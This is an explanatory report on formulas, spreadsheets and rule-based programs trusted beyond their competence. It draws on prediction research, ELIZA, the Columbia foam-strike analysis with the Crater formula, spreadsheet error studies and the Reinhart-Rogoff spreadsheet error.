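# Simple tools trusted with decisions beyond their competence: historical cases and lessons for AI

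## What the tools do and why people had reason to trust them

The tools in this report are formulas, spreadsheets, statistical models and rule-based programs, all of which turn fixed inputs into an output that people act on. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a formula that had been tested only against far smaller fragments. Managers let the flight continue, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The formula was one part of a long series of decisions, but the same problem recurs in finance, welfare and law, where people let a simple tool influence decisions that require knowledge it does not contain.

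People who rely on simple tools generally have reason to trust them. By 2003, psychologists had been comparing simple formulas with experts for about seventy-five years, and the formulas had usually done as well or better. Any explanation of why such tools go wrong has to be consistent with that record.

### The parts of a tool

One of the earliest formulas tested against experts predicted whether prisoners would succeed on parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons and published the results in 1928. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, including age, the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable and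 how many unfavourable.

In Burgess's count, the 21 facts are the inputs, counting is the rule, and the total is the output, which a parole board member would act on. The tool also has a tested range, meaning the conditions under which someone has compared its outputs with what actually happened. This range is easy to forget because it isn't in the formula. For Burgess's count, it is Illinois parolees of the 1920s and the years just before. A clerk could score a prisoner in another state sixty years later just as easily, and the total would look just as good, even though nobody had compared totals with outcomes for such prisoners.

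In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM), the software engineer David Parnas asks programmers to document where a program applies and to make it warn users when they use it outside those limits. A formula on its own can't give such a warning, so someone has to remember its limits.

A decision exceeds a tool when the right answer depends on something missing from the tool's inputs. Sometimes the missing thing is a fact, such as that a prisoner's old accomplices are waiting at the gate. Sometimes it is a purpose, which no amount of extra data will supply. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gives an example of a missing purpose in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to stop an armed person more reliably. Civil liberties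 and minority groups objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides called in ballistics experts, but the experts could not settle the argument because it was largely about what a bullet ought to accomplish, which ballistics cannot determine.

Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the question of what mattered from the question of how each bullet performed. The policymakers said they cared about stopping someone from returning fire, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. Since the policymakers could not agree on how much each should count, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The bullet with the best total stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets had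 no rival that beat them on both effectiveness and harm, so any weighting would have picked one of the eight. Getting people to say what they wanted was harder than applying the formula.

Designers often build a purpose into a tool only through a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the decision is really about. A graduate school, for example, would like to admit people who will flourish over a whole career. Nobody can measure that, and even a researcher who had defined it would need to wait twenty years or more for the answer, so the studies use grades or faculty ratings. The proxy may be sensible, but somebody still chose to substitute it for the real goal.

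### Babbage, Weizenbaum and an old worry

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician who spent years of the 1820s and 1830s trying to build a mechanical calculator, recalled that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had separately asked him whether the machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures. Babbage said he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question. The working portion of his Difference Engine held numbers on columns of toothed wheels. As the operator moved the handle, the engine repeatedly added the number on one column to the number on the next. If the operator set a wheel wrongly, the engine would still add correctly, but the table it produced would be wrong. The mechanism did not represent what the numbers referred to. Babbage once noticed that the engine was in effect solving a quadratic equation as it computed a table related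 to the barometer, though the person who drew up the table had not noticed the equation.

People who accept a printed total without asking what went into it act as if the answer to the members' question were yes, even though the question sounds foolish.

People made a subtler version of the mistake with a program that seemed to converse. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a rule-based system, which applies conditions written by people and learns nothing from data. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. It then tried the templates attached to that keyword until one fitted, and rearranged the pieces into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", a template that looked for "you" followed later by "me" kept only the word between them, "hate", and put "What makes you think I" before it and "you" after it. The program would have copied any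 other word in that position the same way. If the sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a stock remark or went back to an earlier one.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum explained that speakers credit their conversation partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they supply themselves. According to Parnas's column in Communications of the ACM, some users took ELIZA for a person, while others knew it was a program and wanted to consult it anyway. The second reaction is more interesting for the history of tools,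 because in most recorded cases nobody was deceived about what the tool was.

*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) argues that how much understanding a program needs depends on what the conversation is for, and that no human or machine ever has absolute understanding. By 1976, Weizenbaum's position was stricter. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the book distinguishes deciding, a computation that someone could eventually program, from choosing, which requires judgement and can draw on emotions and other non-mathematical factors. It concludes that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

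This is hard to dispute as a claim about purposes, as the Denver bullets illustrate rather well, but it is weaker as a claim about accuracy. Whether a parolee will reoffend and whether a patient will recover are important questions, and wise, compassionate people had been answering them less accurately than a tally.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl drew wide attention to the comparison in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person looks at the information and forms a judgement, while in statistical, or "mechanical", prediction, a fixed procedure combines the information. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same kind of case. Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every study, after a later correction changed the clinicians' one apparent win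 to a tie.

Burgess's parole study was among the oldest. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and they were slightly better than the tally at identifying who would succeed but much worse at identifying who would fail. They left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for every case. In a 1943 study, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview. They roughly matched the equation for women, but for men the equation explained an additional 8 percent of the variance in grades.

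These studies were scattered and uneven in quality, so the later count matters more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, gives the full analysis of a search for every study in English since the 1920s that had tested human against mechanical prediction of health or behaviour. Grove and Meehl summarise the same search, which found 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons. The human judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to medical subspecialists, and the outcomes they predicted included diagnoses, parole violations and bankruptcies. The researchers excluded any study in which the formula had information that the human lacked, but they allowed the reverse, and in most of the studies the human had more information.

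Grove and Meehl counted a win for the formula or the human only where the gap in accuracy was big enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50 percent of the time and 60 percent. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the human did better in 8, and the two were about even in another 64. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. Grove and Meehl looked for something the eight exceptions had in common, such as a type of expert or a field, and found nothing. The experts' level of experience also made little or no difference.

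Formulas and experts tied in nearly half of those studies, so "formulas beat experts" is an overstatement. It is more accurate to say that formulas cost less and rarely do worse. For an organisation choosing how to process thousands of files, that may be reason enough to use one.

### Why crude weights work

Dawes extended the finding to "improper" linear models. A proper linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen to fit past outcomes as well as possible. An improper one gets its weights some other way, such as by intuition, by making them all equal, or even at random. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, compared the two kinds on five sets of data. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

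| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
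| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

The researchers chose only the size of each weight at random. They fixed the direction beforehand, so that higher test scores always counted in an applicant's favour. With the direction right, the size hardly mattered. Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat weights fitted to earlier data in three of the four available comparisons, because fitted weights vary widely when the sample is small. Dawes estimates that fitting is worthwhile only with roughly 15 or 20 observations for every input.

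The table's .19 for the Oregon admissions committee deserves less weight than it usually gets. It rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. The other rows support the argument without it. Grove and Meehl are also less favorable to crude scores than Dawes is. Across their 136 studies, weighted formulas did best, and plain sums of raw scores did not do as well.

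An equal-weight formula can go wrong when it adds raw scores. Dawes imagines two applicants. One has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test, and a grade average of 3.3; the other has 680 and 3.7. If the raw numbers are added, the first applicant wins by 753.3 to 683.7, but only because test scores run to hundreds of points and grades stop at four, so grades barely affect the total. Standardising fixes this by restating each number as a distance from the average, in units of the typical spread. If applicants average 650 on the test with a spread (standard deviation) of 100, and 3.5 in grades with a spread of 0.25, the first applicant is 1.0 above average on the test and 0.8 below it in grades, for a total of 0.2. The second is 0.3 above average on the test and 0.8 above it in grades, for a total of 1.1, and is clearly ahead. Doubling the weight of the test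 narrows the gap to 1.2 against 1.4, but the second applicant still leads. The test would have to count about 2.3 times as much as grades to reverse the order.

There is a mathematical reason why adding helps. Take *m* standardised inputs whose correlations with the outcome are *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and let *c* be the average correlation of the inputs with one another. The plain sum then correlates with the outcome at

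(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ) / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*c*).

If three inputs each correlate .30 with the outcome and .20 with one another, their sum correlates .44 with the outcome. If the three were copies of one another (*c* = 1), the sum would stay at .30. So combining inputs improves a simple score when each predicts the outcome a little and they do not duplicate one another.

Experts are still needed. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. A study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died, supports both points. Doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression formula that used only the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

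Researchers also fitted a formula to each judge's past predictions and used it in the judge's place. The formula predicted better than the judge for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists diagnosing from personality profiles, and for every one of the Illinois students predicting grades. It applies the judge's policy the same way each time, without being swayed by context or distractions as a person is. Randomly weighted formulas did about as well as the copies of the judges, so this consistency seems to matter more than how skillfully the judges weighted the information.

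All these results are relative, which is what people who build tools on them most easily forget. A dean objected to Dawes that a formula correlating .4 with later ratings was no great advance on a committee's .2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16 percent of the variation is better than explaining 4 percent, and asked why anyone supposed that the other 84 percent was predictable at all. Both were right, because a tool can be the best predictor available and still be wrong about a great many of the individuals it scores. Evidence that it beats the committee is a reason to prefer it to the committee, but not to treat its output as a fact about a person.

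### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 percent, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula, because the professor almost certainly won't go, and a broken leg is too rare for any equation to include.

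The example is persuasive partly because the fact is certain, anyone can verify it, and its effect on the outcome is obvious. Most of the reasons people give for overruling a formula are much less solid, such as an impression from an interview or a feeling that this applicant is different. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues collected, the experts had extra information and could have used it to spot broken legs, but they beat the formula in only 8 of the 136. Dawes tells of a hospital in Ann Arbor that gave up a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. The clinicians' errors were harder to see, but as far as Dawes knew, no one had ever found a clinician who did better than the formula.

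People can find exceptions too often and abandon a tool that was serving them well, or they can keep following the formula despite a fact it doesn't account for, such as the professor's broken leg. Experiments on automation bias are about the second mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to do nothing when it gives no warning, despite other available evidence. Parnas remarks that people can use rules of thumb safely because most people will balk when a rule suggests something stupid, whereas a computer will carry on. That safeguard works only if someone is able to notice the problem and free to act on it.

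### What has to be true before trust is earned

The favourable studies were possible only because certain conditions held, and their results carry over to a new use when the same conditions hold there.

A simple tool is reliable only while its task stays the same. Around 1964 a student at Carnegie Mellon, Robert Dupchak, built a small box that played a coin-matching game and consistently beat Parnas and his fellow students. The box only recorded an opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could defeat it. Other tools can fail in a similar way when the people they judge learn the rule, or when conditions change for reasons nobody intended.

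Someone also has to measure the outcome separately from the tool. Dawes reports a crude formula for marital happiness, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they make love. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more. The difference correlated .40 with ratings of happiness in Oregon and .81 in Texas. Dawes suspected that the Texas figure was so high because the couples there rated their happiness after doing the counting. One participant decided on a divorce after seeing the tally. Agreement between the score and the outcome proves little when the score can shape the outcome. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recommends asking about the relationship first and counting afterwards.

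The results also have to come back to whoever runs the tool, including results for the cases it turned away. Admissions offices hardly ever get these, since a rejected applicant never receives a faculty rating. Dawes describes a waiter who expects poor tips from certain customers, serves them carelessly, gets a poor tip and feels vindicated. An automatic flag can produce the same false confirmation at scale if nobody checks what it missed. Dawes sensibly advised clinicians to write their predictions down beforehand and keep the record.

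Finally, the new cases have to resemble the tested ones. This condition is the easiest to break without noticing, because the tool doesn't show when a case is different.

### What a list of failures cannot show

Inquiries, lawsuits and audits begin after something has gone wrong, so no commission investigates a parole score that worked tolerably for thirty years. A collection of failures therefore doesn't show how often the tools fail. Ten disasters would be damning if they came from twenty tools but close to reassuring if they came from a million. The cases also tend to leave out the comparison Meehl insisted on, between how the tool did and how people would have done without it, even though some people would have done worse.

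Dawes complained that a single vivid exception ("I knew someone once...") sways people more than a table summarising hundreds of cases, and accounts of disasters can sway them in the same way. But the research is selective too. Grove and Meehl could include a study only if someone had recorded the outcomes and scored both the formula and the human judges against them, so they could not count a tool that nobody ever checked. Their 136 studies therefore show how well formulas do where people test them and leave open how well they do everywhere else. A good inquiry into a failure can establish how a particular wrong output got from the tool into a decision, and who had the chance to stop it. That finding is narrower, but more useful for preventing other failures.

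## A formula used outside its tested range: the Columbia foam strike

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, with thirteen members and a staff of more than 120, spent nearly seven months investigating the loss of Columbia. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) traces a formula's wrong output in unusual detail and reproduces the engineers' emails, transcripts of the managers' meetings and the formula.

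The foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Cameras recorded the strike, but none had a clear view of the point of impact. Light, brittle tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard heat-resistant composite, formed its front edge. Both protected the wing's aluminium frame from the heat of re-entry, so a hole in either could be fatal. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, and over the first weekend a Boeing analyst estimated the damage with Crater, the shuttle program's official tool for such estimates.

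### The formula and its limits

Crater began in 1966, during the Apollo program, as an equation for the pits that micrometeoroids make. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985, and they mostly used it on launch days to judge whether ice falling from the tank was a threat. In the board's report it reads:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*ₚ^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*ₜ^(1/4) × *ρ*ₜ^(1/6))

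- *p* is the depth of the hole in the tile.
- *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the piece of foam.
- *ρ*ₚ is the density of the foam.
- *V* is the part of the foam's velocity that points straight into the tile.
- *V*₀ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. Below it there is no hole.
- *S*ₜ and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's compressive strength and density.
- 0.0195 is a constant taken from experiments.

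Bigger, denser or faster foam makes a deeper hole, and a stronger or denser tile makes a shallower one. The board's two tables of limits, combined here, show which values had been tested in experiments.

| Quantity | Tested or approved limit | Columbia's foam | Inside the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Size as a block | 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches | No |
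| Size as a cylinder | 3 inches long, 3/8 inch wide | 20 inches long, 6 inches wide | No |
| Diameter *d* in the equation | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density, pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second | Yes |
| Type of tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and the denser LI-2200 | Only LI-900 |

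The foam's density, speed and proportions were within the tested range, but its size was not, because nobody had believed that bigger debris could reach the shuttle. The tests had also never covered the denser of the two kinds of tile, and they had hit only single tiles, whereas a 20-inch block would strike several at once.

In the formula, depth varies as *L*^0.45 × *d*^0.55 when everything else is fixed. The cylinder used for Columbia was 6.7 times as long as the test cylinder, which multiplies the predicted depth by 2.35, and 16 times as wide, which multiplies it by another 4.6. Together, these make the predicted hole about 10.8 times as deep. The factor is about 6.3 when the comparison is with the largest test block instead, and no experiment supported either extrapolation.

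The engineers didn't keep everything else fixed, because they also assumed that a bigger piece of foam needs less speed to break the coating. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, a set of briefing slides by Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), lists the thresholds found in tests, which fall from 542 feet per second for a piece of about a tenth of a cubic inch to 208 for one of 3 cubic inches. The engineers used a threshold of 33 feet per second for Columbia's foam, which they estimated at the time to be 1,920 cubic inches.

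The result depended heavily on that threshold. Foam striking at 720 feet per second and an angle of 10 degrees has a speed of only 125 feet per second perpendicular to the tile. The slides give a hole 3.4 inches deep with a threshold of 33 feet per second, and 2.5 inches deep with a threshold twice as high. The formula gives no hole with the threshold of 208 feet per second from the largest test piece.

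### Two warnings, both discounted

Crater was used far outside its tested range, but its predictions were alarming rather than falsely reassuring. Parker and colleagues compared them with the thickness of the tiles at six places under the wing. In six of their nine combinations of place and tile type, the predicted hole was deeper than the tile. The worst was 4.7 inches, in a tile less than 3 inches thick. Taken at face value, this meant that hot gas could burn through the wing.

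The engineers discounted Crater's prediction for two reasons. In tests with small pieces, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so they regarded it as conservative. The formula also ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and they concluded that the foam would stop there.

Both reasons had some merit, but the first used the formula's record with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches to correct its answer for a piece hundreds of times larger. A formula that overstates the damage from small pieces may not overstate it from large ones. The slides contained a hint of this. After a 1992 flight, inspectors had found a gouge half an inch deep, and a similarly large piece of foam was missing from the tank. With estimated values for that strike, Crater gave 0.53 inches, only slightly more than the actual depth. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the angle was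 a guess and two more degrees would have tripled the calculated depth.

For the panels on the front edge of the wing, the team used a separate formula similar to Crater. It was meant to help designers decide how thick to make the panels. Engineers had checked it in 1984 by firing ice cylinders 3.75 inches long and 0.875 inches wide, but no one had tested foam on panels. For a panel 0.233 inches thick, the formula predicted a depth of 0.23 inches at an impact angle of 15 degrees and 0.28 inches, enough to go through the panel, at 20 degrees. Another group had traced 15 possible strikes, and only one landed on the front edge, at 21 degrees.

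So the result from this formula was also a warning. The team reasoned that foam is softer and less dense than ice, and judged that a panel would survive a hit at 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with that, but nobody analyzed the panels further. The team's reasoning did not account for weight. An ice cylinder of that size weighs about 0.07 pounds, while investigators later estimated that the foam weighed 1.67 pounds, more than twenty times as much.

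### Who ran the analysis

The analyst who ran Crater had formal training and a certificate from Boeing, but had used the program only twice before. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the analyst had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam and did not consult the more experienced staff at Huntington Beach, California.

Those staff had run or supervised the Crater work until that month, when Boeing finished moving it to Houston. Columbia's flight was the first without them. In an October 2002 risk assessment, the shuttle program predicted that the move would make missions riskier until the end of 2003, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave differing accounts of how well Boeing prepared the newcomers. In one chapter of its report, it said interviews suggested that the training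 in Houston was good, but in another it found the training uneven.

Experience might well have helped, because knowing a formula's limits is a separate skill from running it, and the Huntington Beach engineers were the most likely to have that skill. But the Houston team knew that the foam was far bigger than anything tested, since its own slides gave both volumes, and this information was lost only later.

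### What reached the managers

The slide with the two volumes had a title stating that test data indicated "conservatism" for tile penetration, and the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 was at the very bottom. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, analysed the slide for the board and suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

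At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range of its test data. But the team itself also concluded that its limited analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing aloud, without the slides, for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. McCormack called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and said there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this", referring to the formula's inputs: the size of the foam, the place it hit and the angle. In the transcript McCormack never mentions that the formula might not work for such an object at all, and a listener could not have guessed it. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, asked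 whether the damage would only mean replacing tiles after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

The crew had already had their answer. The night before, a flight director had emailed them that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### What the tests found

After the accident, NASA still relied heavily on Crater, and one of its working groups wanted the new impact tests to validate the formula. Partly for this reason, the board took a more active part in the testing. Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas fired blocks of foam from a gas gun at tiles and at panels that had flown on other shuttles.

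The tiles suffered insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees, so the team had been right that Crater overestimated the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an appendix by James Walker of the same institute, explains why. A tile starts to crush when the pressure on it passes about 50 pounds per square inch, and that pressure depends on the foam's speed perpendicular to the surface. In Walker's simulations, a one-inch cube of foam at 700 feet per second left a tile undamaged at 15 degrees and cratered it at 23. On this account, a large piece must hit about as fast as a small one to start damaging a tile, so the threshold of 33 feet per second was probably far too low.

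A panel, by contrast, breaks when the total load on it is too great. That load is the pressure multiplied by the area the foam covers, so the foam's size matters a great deal even when the foam is soft.

The first panel hit developed a 5.5-inch crack, which alone would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. On 7 July 2003 the engineers fired 1.67 pounds of foam at panel 8, the most likely site of the real strike, at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25 degrees. The foam made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the damage surprised the testers, and that board member Scott Hubbard said the test had established the "direct cause" of the accident.

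The engineers had thus overruled two warnings on similar grounds, and they were right about the tiles and wrong about the panel. With what they had in January, they could not have known which warning was correct. Better tools existed that simulate the physics of an impact instead of fitting a curve to old tests. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* describes how results from one of them, LS-DYNA, successfully matched the panel 8 test. But NASA and Boeing had not approved such programs for this work, because checking them against experiments takes time, while Crater gave its results quickly.

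### If the analyst had declined to answer

If the analyst had reported that weekend that the foam was outside Crater's range and that no prediction was possible, the obvious next step would have been to look at the wing. Engineers and a contractor's manager made three requests for pictures, which military telescopes or satellites might have supplied. On 22 January the Defense Department began preparing to take them, but NASA called off the effort within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them knew of one, but nobody asked the Debris Assessment Team.

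The managers turned the pictures down two days before they heard the Crater results, so those results can't have been the reason. Senior managers had been saying since 17 January, before any analysis, that the strike was no threat. Foam had come off the tank on most flights without destroying a shuttle, and they had come to treat the damage as a repair job. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance. Ham also thought nothing could be done about serious damage.

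There is direct evidence, however, that the analysis helped delay efforts to get pictures. On the day of the cancellation, the deputy to the shuttle's head of vehicle engineering told colleagues to wait for the analysis before asking for any. A week later NASA accepted a new offer of military help, but only as a low priority, on the grounds that managers had already found no threat to the flight. Nobody took any pictures. An early refusal would have removed the excuse for waiting, and perhaps also the excuse for the low priority.

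In a study for the board, NASA found that a rescue was conceivable if managers had known for certain about the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. The shuttle Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have kept their air breathable until 15 February. Crater was run over the weekend before the 22 January deadline, but the briefing took place on the 24th, two days after it.

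Even so, a refusal alone would probably not have been enough. The managers required proof that the shuttle was in danger before they would seek pictures, and the engineers needed pictures to prove it, so "we cannot tell" had the same effect as "no problem". A refusal helps only if someone is then required to act. The board recommended physics-based models with damage thresholds that would trigger an inspection in orbit. It also wanted pictures of every shuttle in orbit to be a standard requirement, so that engineers would not have to prove a need for them.

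## Spreadsheets that carried errors into policy

The engineers who ran Crater knew the foam was far bigger than anything in the formula's tests. People who rely on a spreadsheet often have no such warning, because the mistake may be in a formula nobody is looking at.

Each cell in a spreadsheet holds either a number or a formula that refers to other cells, so changing one number changes everything that depends on it. Dan Bricklin had the idea in 1978 as a student at Harvard Business School, while working on a merger assignment with paper ledgers that he had to rework whenever one figure changed. He and the programmer Bob Frankston released the first electronic spreadsheet, VisiCalc, in late 1979. For *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, Levy (1984) interviewed early users, including an accountant who had spent 20 hours on calculations that now took 15 minutes.

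Levy also noticed that a spreadsheet makes assumptions look like results. Suppose a company wants to know how a 5 percent price rise would affect its sales. The person building the model may use a study showing that sales would fall by 6 percent, or may assume a fall of 1 percent to impress a lender. Either way, the sheet shows a precise sales figure that looks as certain as a known expense like rent. Mitch Kapor, whose company sold the spreadsheet program 1-2-3, told Levy that people looking at the final results had "no way of knowing what the rules are" unless somebody told them. Readers can click on a cell to see its formula, but few will check thousands of cells.

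### How often spreadsheets are wrong

To measure error rates, researchers give people a word problem with a known answer, ask them to build a spreadsheet for it, and count the wrong cells. One problem asks for a contractor's bid to build a wall. Two workers will each work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour, plus 20 percent for benefits, so labour costs 2 × 3 × 8 × $10 × 1.2 = $576. With $720 of lava rock and a 30 percent profit, the bid should be $1,684.80. Someone who forgets the second worker will bid $1,310.40, which looks just as plausible.

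*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people working alone in 14 experiments got an average of 3.9 percent of cells wrong. Professional programmers make mistakes at about the same rate per line of code. In one task, called the wall problem, 53 percent of the errors were omissions, mostly of the number of workers, days or hours, although Panko thinks the problem's wording made omissions unusually common. Only 3 percent were mechanical slips such as typing errors.

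Small error rates matter because a final figure can depend on many cells. If each formula has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* formulas are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 formulas, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Error rate per formula | Chance that 25 formulas are all right | Chance that 100 formulas are all right |
|---|---|---|
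| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 3.9% | 37% | 2% |

The independence assumption is a simplification because people copy formulas. One mistake may appear in fifty cells, and fifty copies of a correct formula don't carry fifty separate risks. But audits of spreadsheets in real use also find errors in most of them. Of the 85 spreadsheets Panko lists that auditors examined closely, usually for several days each, 94 percent contained errors. Commercial firms did most of these audits, and their clients may have had particular reasons to worry about their spreadsheets.

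Many spreadsheet errors are harmless. Powell, Lawson and Baker had found errors in 0.8 to 1.8 percent of formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets. Their *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007) examined 25 more to see how much the errors mattered. According to the summary in *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), the spreadsheets' developers confirmed 117 errors, of which 47 had no effect on the numbers and the largest had an effect of $100 million. These counts may be too low, because the inspectors of the first 50 spreadsheets spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010).

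Checking helps less than people expect. Panko reports that inspectors found an average of 60 percent of the errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. At that rate, inspecting the 100-formula example would raise the chance that no errors remain from 37 percent to only about 67 percent. Some errors are also much harder to see than others. In one study, experienced developers searched for 14 planted errors, and each of the three hardest was found by fewer than 10 percent of the developers.

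*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a comparison in which business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet work made errors about as often as undergraduates. Working together seemed to help. Students working alone got 5.6 percent of cells wrong, compared with 3.8 percent for pairs and 1.9 percent for groups of four. Better software may also help. *Kale* (2026) describes an experiment with a redesigned spreadsheet. In four of seven situations, the redesign eliminated errors that had affected more than half of Google Sheets users, but it could not always expand a range of cells to include new data.

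Whether a spreadsheet error does damage depends largely on what people use the spreadsheet for. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported failures, including the division error in a risk calculation at the bank JPMorgan. Wrong formulas, mistyped data and mistakes in moving data accounted for 71 of them. The collection shows that the mistakes behind serious failures are usually ordinary, but it can't show how often spreadsheets fail, because it leaves out errors that people caught and never made public.

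### Reinhart and Rogoff: five missing rows and two larger choices

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt and growth in 20 advanced economies since the Second World War. They sorted the years by each country's debt relative to its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. They reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year when debt was above 90 percent of GDP.

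Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce the result. His teacher Robert Pollin at first assumed that Herndon was wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet in early April 2013. Within weeks, Herndon, Ash and Pollin reported in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013) that average growth above the 90 percent threshold was actually 2.2 percent.

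Herndon and colleagues identified three main causes of the low average growth that "Growth in a Time of Debt" reported for high-debt years, and calculated the effect of each. A spreadsheet formula that should have averaged 20 countries stopped five rows short, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. "Growth in a Time of Debt" also excluded some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It averaged each country's high-debt years first and then gave every country equal weight, however many such years it had.

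| Calculation | Average growth when debt is above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All available data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Five rows omitted, nothing else changed | 1.9% |
| Early years excluded, nothing else changed | 1.9% |
| Countries counted equally, nothing else changed | 1.9% |
| Early years excluded and countries counted equally | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error for New Zealand | −0.1% |

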